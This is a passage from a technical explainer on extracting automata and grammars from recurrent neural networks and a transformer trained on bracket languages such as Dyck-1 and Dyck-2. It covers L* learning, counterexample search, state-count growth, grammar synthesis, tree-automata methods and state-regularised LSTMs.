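| `)` | reject | reject | reject | cannot be completed |

Each distinct row becomes a state. To find the transitions, L* extends each string by one symbol and matches the result to the row with the same answers. For example, `(()` has the same row as `(`, so a closing bracket leads from two open brackets to one. The string `(((` has the same row as `)`, so this automaton rejects anything deeper than 2, and the next counterexample is `((()))`.

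Equivalence queries are the difficult part because nobody can compare a network with an automaton on every string. Weiss and colleagues look for disagreements using a coarse division of the network's state space. Suppose `(` and `((` fall into the same region but lead to different states of the proposed automaton. The automaton distinguishes them by the continuation `)`, so the procedure runs the network on `()` and `(()`. If the network accepts the first and rejects the second, the automaton was right and the procedure splits the region. Any other result gives a counterexample.

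Every counterexample is an input on which the network and the extracted automaton really differ, and every state in the final automaton reflects a difference in the network's outputs, so poor clustering can't create extra states. But the search for counterexamples can stop too early. In one experiment with LSTMs, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### Accuracy and counterexamples

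Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU and a two-layer LSTM on balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z, nested up to 11 deep. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The team gave each extraction 400 seconds and also tried finding counterexamples by testing random strings. Accuracy here means how often the extracted automaton agrees with the network on the network's training strings.

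| Search for counterexamples | GRU: accuracy | GRU: depth reached | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| divided state space | 99.98% | 8 | 99.98% | 8 |
| random strings | 87.12% | 2 | 94.19% | 3 |

For the LSTM, the first counterexamples were `))`, `(())` and `((()))`, as in the worked example, and each later one made the automaton one level deeper. The search found nine counterexamples, taking 1.4 to 14.0 seconds for each. Random testing found only three, and the third took 231.5 seconds.

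The GRU's automata grew the same way at first, but the second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. A GRU and an LSTM can therefore produce the same series of automata even though they count differently.

The method also found errors in networks with perfect scores on both their training and test sets:

| Network | Correct strings | A string it wrongly accepted | Search time |
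|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | simple email addresses | `25.net` | 1.6 s |
| LSTM | the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats and letters allowed | `aca11` | 85.4 s |
| GRU | simple lists in square brackets | `[[,]` | 7.1 s |

In the digit task, L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. If the search had stopped there, the researchers would have concluded that the LSTM had learned the rule. After 400 seconds, the extracted automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on all its training strings. For the email network, even a 134-state automaton matched the network little better than chance.

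### How fast the automaton grows

The number of states an automaton needs at each depth can distinguish a counter from a stack. The following derivation leaves out the reject state and allows at most m open brackets in total.

In Dyck-1, only the depth matters, so there is one state for each depth from 0 to m. In Shuffle-2, the automaton needs a state for each pair of counts. At depth d there are d + 1 such pairs, from d round brackets and no square ones to the reverse. In Dyck-2, it needs a state for every possible stack, and there are 2ᵈ stacks of depth d. Adding up the depths gives

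$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Dyck-1:}\quad & m+1\\
\text{Shuffle-2:}\quad & 1+2+\dots+(m+1)=\frac{(m+1)(m+2)}{2}\\
\text{Dyck-2:}\quad & 1+2+4+\dots+2^m=2^{m+1}-1
\end{aligned}
$$

No automaton with fewer states would work, because each state has a sequence of closing brackets that completes the string from that state and no other. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) gives the general formula for stacks with any number of symbols, which agrees with the last line.

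| Maximum depth m | Dyck-1 | Shuffle-2 | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 63 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 2,047 |

At depth 2, Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 differ by a single state, because `([` and `[(` share a state in Shuffle-2 but not in Dyck-2. One spurious state in the extracted automaton could hide this difference, so the comparison is convincing only at greater depths.

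Extracting an automaton for Dyck-2 at those depths takes a lot of computation. Each test in the L* table can succeed from only one state, so L* needs a separate column for every state except the reject state. At depth 10, the complete table has 275 entries for Dyck-1, 17,754 for Shuffle-2 and about 16.8 million for Dyck-2. If each counterexample adds one column, as in the version Weiss and colleagues describe, Dyck-2 requires more than 2,000 counterexamples. Their LSTM averaged about five seconds per counterexample, and at that rate the search alone would take nearly three hours.

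Checking particular pairs of strings takes less computation. If the extracted automaton sends `([` and `[(` to different states, it provides a continuation that the network accepts after one and rejects after the other. A network that stores only counts could not distinguish the two strings.

### What a finite extraction cannot establish

An automaton that is correct to depth 8 gives no information about depth 9. The network might keep counting, or it might have eight slots and fail at the next bracket. Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTMs, for example, were nearly perfect on strings of the training lengths but did much worse on longer ones.

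The growth curve has the same limitation. Dyck-2 needs 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 states for depths 1 to 5. A degree-4 polynomial fits all five numbers exactly but predicts 123 states at depth 6 instead of the correct 127. The number of combinations that a fixed set of counters can hold also grows polynomially, so the first few depths cannot rule out a machine with enough counters. Growth that stayed exponential over many depths would be evidence against the saturated LSTM that Merrill analysed, but every trained network has a finite number of states, so the growth must eventually stop.

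Some methods provide a statistical guarantee instead of trying to prove equivalence. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Mayr, Yovine and Visca, uses "probably approximately correct" automata. With a chosen level of confidence, such an automaton disagrees with the network on at most a chosen fraction of strings sampled from a given distribution. Zuurmond's Leiden University thesis combined L* with this kind of sampling. The method accurately learned regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognise, but struggled with context-free languages, the wider class that includes Dyck-1 and Dyck-2.

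Nested brackets show why the distribution of test strings matters. Of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 round brackets, 16,796 are balanced, and only 2,755 of those go deeper than 5. An automaton that is correct only to depth 5 disagrees with a perfect Dyck-1 network on just 0.26% of strings. A test that tolerates 0.5% disagreement could accept this automaton, even though it rejects every balanced string deeper than 5. Sampling more deep strings would help, but only up to the greatest depth sampled.

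### From a series of automata to a grammar

In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) use the whole series of automata that L* produces, not just the last one. If each automaton extends the previous one in the same way, they infer a rule for the extension and assume it can be applied indefinitely.

For aⁿbⁿ, the ideal series begins as follows, with state 0 as the start and state 2 as the only accepting state:

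| Automaton | Transitions added | Strings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0 to 1 on a, 1 to 2 on b | `ab` |
| second | 1 to 3 on a, 3 to 4 on b, 4 to 2 on b | `ab`, `aabb` |
| third | 3 to 5 on a, 5 to 6 on b, 6 to 4 on b | `ab`, `aabb`, `aaabbb` |

Each step inserts another `ab` at the state between the previous a and b. An extra b transition then connects the inserted piece to the rest of the automaton. The algorithm finds the new states, identifies the pattern they form and looks up where it is attached. Here it infers one starting pattern, `ab`, and one rule, which allows another `ab` in the middle. As a grammar, this is

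$$
Z \to ab \qquad\qquad Z \to a\,Z\,b,
$$

where Z stands for any string in the language. Applying the second rule twice and then the first gives `aaabbb`.

Brackets need a slightly different kind of insertion. In Dyck-2, several pairs can stand side by side inside another pair, as in `(()[])`. The inserted pattern therefore loops back to its starting state, so the automaton can read it any number of times.

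Automata extracted from real networks are noisier. A step may add a wrong pattern or several patterns at once, and the first few automata are often completely wrong. Yellin and Weiss therefore count how often each pattern is added and discard those added only once.

They tested the method on 15 languages, using two-layer LSTMs with ten units per layer that had learned only from correct strings. The method recovered a correct grammar for ten languages and a partly correct one for another. Some of the results were:

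| Language | Automata in the series | Patterns before and after filtering | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 18 | 1, 1 | correct |
| Dyck-2 | 24 | 2, 2 | correct |
| Dyck-3 | 22 | 5, 4 | partly correct |
| Dyck-4 | 30 | 6, 4 | correct |
| n copies of `ab` or `cd`, then n of `ef` or `gh` | 14 | 6, 4 | incorrect |

For Dyck-2, the two patterns were added 11 times each over 23 steps, so nearly every step added a single pair of brackets in one place rather than a whole new level of nesting. An automaton taken from the middle of such a series is likely to be complete only to a shallow depth, so its number of states should not be compared directly with 2^(m+1) - 1.

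Three of the four failures involved alternatives such as `ab` or `cd`. L* added the alternatives in separate steps, and the algorithm could not combine them into one rule. In the fourth, the extracted automata required an extra letter between every pair of brackets. For Dyck-3, some combinations of brackets appeared too rarely in the series, and one wrong pattern appeared twice and passed the filter.

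The correct grammars allow unlimited depth because Yellin and Weiss assume that the pattern continues. They do this deliberately, because they want a grammar that generalises further than the network does. The Dyck-2 grammar is therefore good evidence that the LSTM distinguished bracket types in a regular way at shallow depths, but not that it contains a stack.

### Learning grammars from trees

Turning each string into a tree also lets a small machine describe unlimited nesting. In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021) adapted a version of L* that learns automata for trees. Their method applies to visibly pushdown languages, in which each input symbol determines whether the machine pushes, pops or leaves the stack alone. Dyck-2 is visibly pushdown because opening brackets always push and closing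 brackets always pop, but Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) note in a comment on the paper that the set of palindromes is not.

In the tree, each opening bracket has two branches. One contains everything inside the pair, and the other starts with the matching closing bracket and continues with whatever follows. Because the tree already joins each pair, a tree automaton with very few states can check nesting of any depth. Barbot and colleagues look for disagreements between the grammar and the network using random strings and a guided search through the network's internal states. They report good preliminary results.

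The encoding matches the brackets before learning begins, so a compact grammar learned this way is not evidence that the network matches brackets with a stack. The method also treats every string with unmatched brackets as rejected, without running the network on it.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, show how much this can hide. They replaced the search through internal states with random sampling of trees, which works for any network that accepts or rejects strings. They then added a check that runs the network on the unmatched strings that come up during learning.

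On 15 artificial visibly pushdown languages, the check made 24,228 queries and found no unmatched string that the target accepted, as expected. It found many in a transformer trained on Dyck-1:

| Learner | Queries on unmatched strings | Accepted by the transformer | States in the tree automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats them all as rejected | 78 | 33 | 2 |
| uses the transformer's answers | 12,001 | 9,535 | 53 |

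The first learner extracted exactly the Dyck-1 grammar, although the transformer also accepted thousands of unbalanced strings, some with too many opening brackets and others with too many closing ones. The learner chose these strings as it ran, so their number is not an estimate of how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general.

da Silva and Yovine did not test LSTMs, but the problem clearly applies to them. A single counter that accepts whenever it ends at zero accepts `())(`, and a learner that never runs such strings would still extract a perfect Dyck-1 grammar from it.

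### Training control and memory to stay apart

A pushdown automaton has a finite control unit and a separate stack, but an ordinary LSTM has no such division. Sun and colleagues built the division into their network by connecting a recurrent controller to an external stack. After training, they grouped the controller's states into discrete ones and obtained complete pushdown automata for balanced brackets, aⁿbⁿ and palindromes with a marked centre. These automata work for strings of any length because the stack is a known part of the machine. Extracting a pushdown automaton from an ordinary LSTM would also require finding the stack.

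Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, encourage a similar division inside the LSTM. Their networks learn k fixed vectors, called centroids, that act as the states of the control unit. At each step the network computes a hidden state u as usual, compares it with each centroid s_i and replaces it with a weighted average:

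$$
\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u \cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u \cdot s_j/\tau)}, \qquad h = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i.
$$

A smaller temperature τ brings the hidden state h closer to a single centroid. The cell state is not restricted in this way, so training favors storing counts there. Peephole connections feed the cell state directly into the gates.

A GRU has no separate cell state, so with a small enough τ it becomes a finite automaton. Wang and colleagues extracted this automaton by recording which centroid most often follows each pair of centroid and input symbol. They recovered the smallest correct automaton for each of the five regular languages they tried, even when the network had 50 centroids available.

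For LSTMs, they used brackets mixed with letters, with training strings up to depth 5 and validation strings from depth 6 to 10. The error rates after training on about 22,000 strings were:

| Test strings | Ordinary LSTM | Regularised LSTM | Regularised LSTM with peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| depth 5, up to 200 symbols | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| depth 10, up to 200 symbols | 20.7% | 22.7% | 0.4% |
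| depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

Regularisation alone did not help here, and the comparison has no LSTM with peepholes alone, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the peepholes. On palindromes, where the team tested all four versions, the error on strings of up to 100 symbols was 31.2% for the ordinary LSTM, about 28% with peepholes or regularisation alone, and 10.5% with both.

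When trained on only about 1,000 bracket strings, the best version still had an error rate of 38.0% at depth 20, so regularisation does not guarantee an exact counter. Wang and colleagues say their networks behave more like pushdown automata, but a counter is enough for this bracket language. The palindromes are a better test of memory for order, and on these the best version's error rate rose to 29.8% for strings of up to 500 symbols.

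The separation is also incomplete. In most experiments τ was 1, so h was a mixture of centroids whose exact proportions could carry some extra information.

### From matching behaviour to a mechanism

Wang and colleagues plotted two ten-unit networks trained on the bracket language and found the count in different places. The ordinary LSTM kept the count mainly in the hidden state and less clearly in the cell state, and both states drifted. The regularised LSTM with peepholes switched between two hidden states, one for accepting and one for rejecting, while a single cell counted the open brackets in equal steps. On strings that both networks classify correctly, extraction would give the same automaton for both.

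The same is true of the three kinds of memory described earlier. With one bracket type and a maximum depth of 3, they correspond to the automaton's states as follows:

| Automaton state | Counter | Slots | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing open | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| one open | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| two open | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.3125 |
| three open | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.328 |

The L* algorithm returns the smallest automaton consistent with the network's answers, so it only shows which strings the network must represent differently. If two strings lead to different automaton states, the network's state must also differ, because some continuation produces different answers after each. But strings that share an automaton state may still produce very different cell states.

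To identify the mechanism, a researcher must connect the automaton to the cells. The researcher first runs the network on many strings, labels each recorded cell state with the state the automaton reaches on that string, and compares the groups of cell states that share a label. If the network uses one of these three kinds of memory, the cells should change from group to group as the matching column above describes.

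The groups can also reveal memory that the task doesn't require. In Shuffle-2, the strings `([` and `[(` lead to the same automaton state. If their cell states form two clusters that persist as the network reads more brackets, the network is storing the order of the brackets, although counts would be enough. L* would not detect this, and clustering alone would not show that the difference has no effect on the network's outputs.

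The last step is to test the mapping with the copying method described earlier. The researcher takes the values of the cells thought to hold the count after three open brackets and copies them into a run with one open bracket. If the mapping is correct, the network should then accept after exactly three closing brackets, as the automaton does from its "three open" state.
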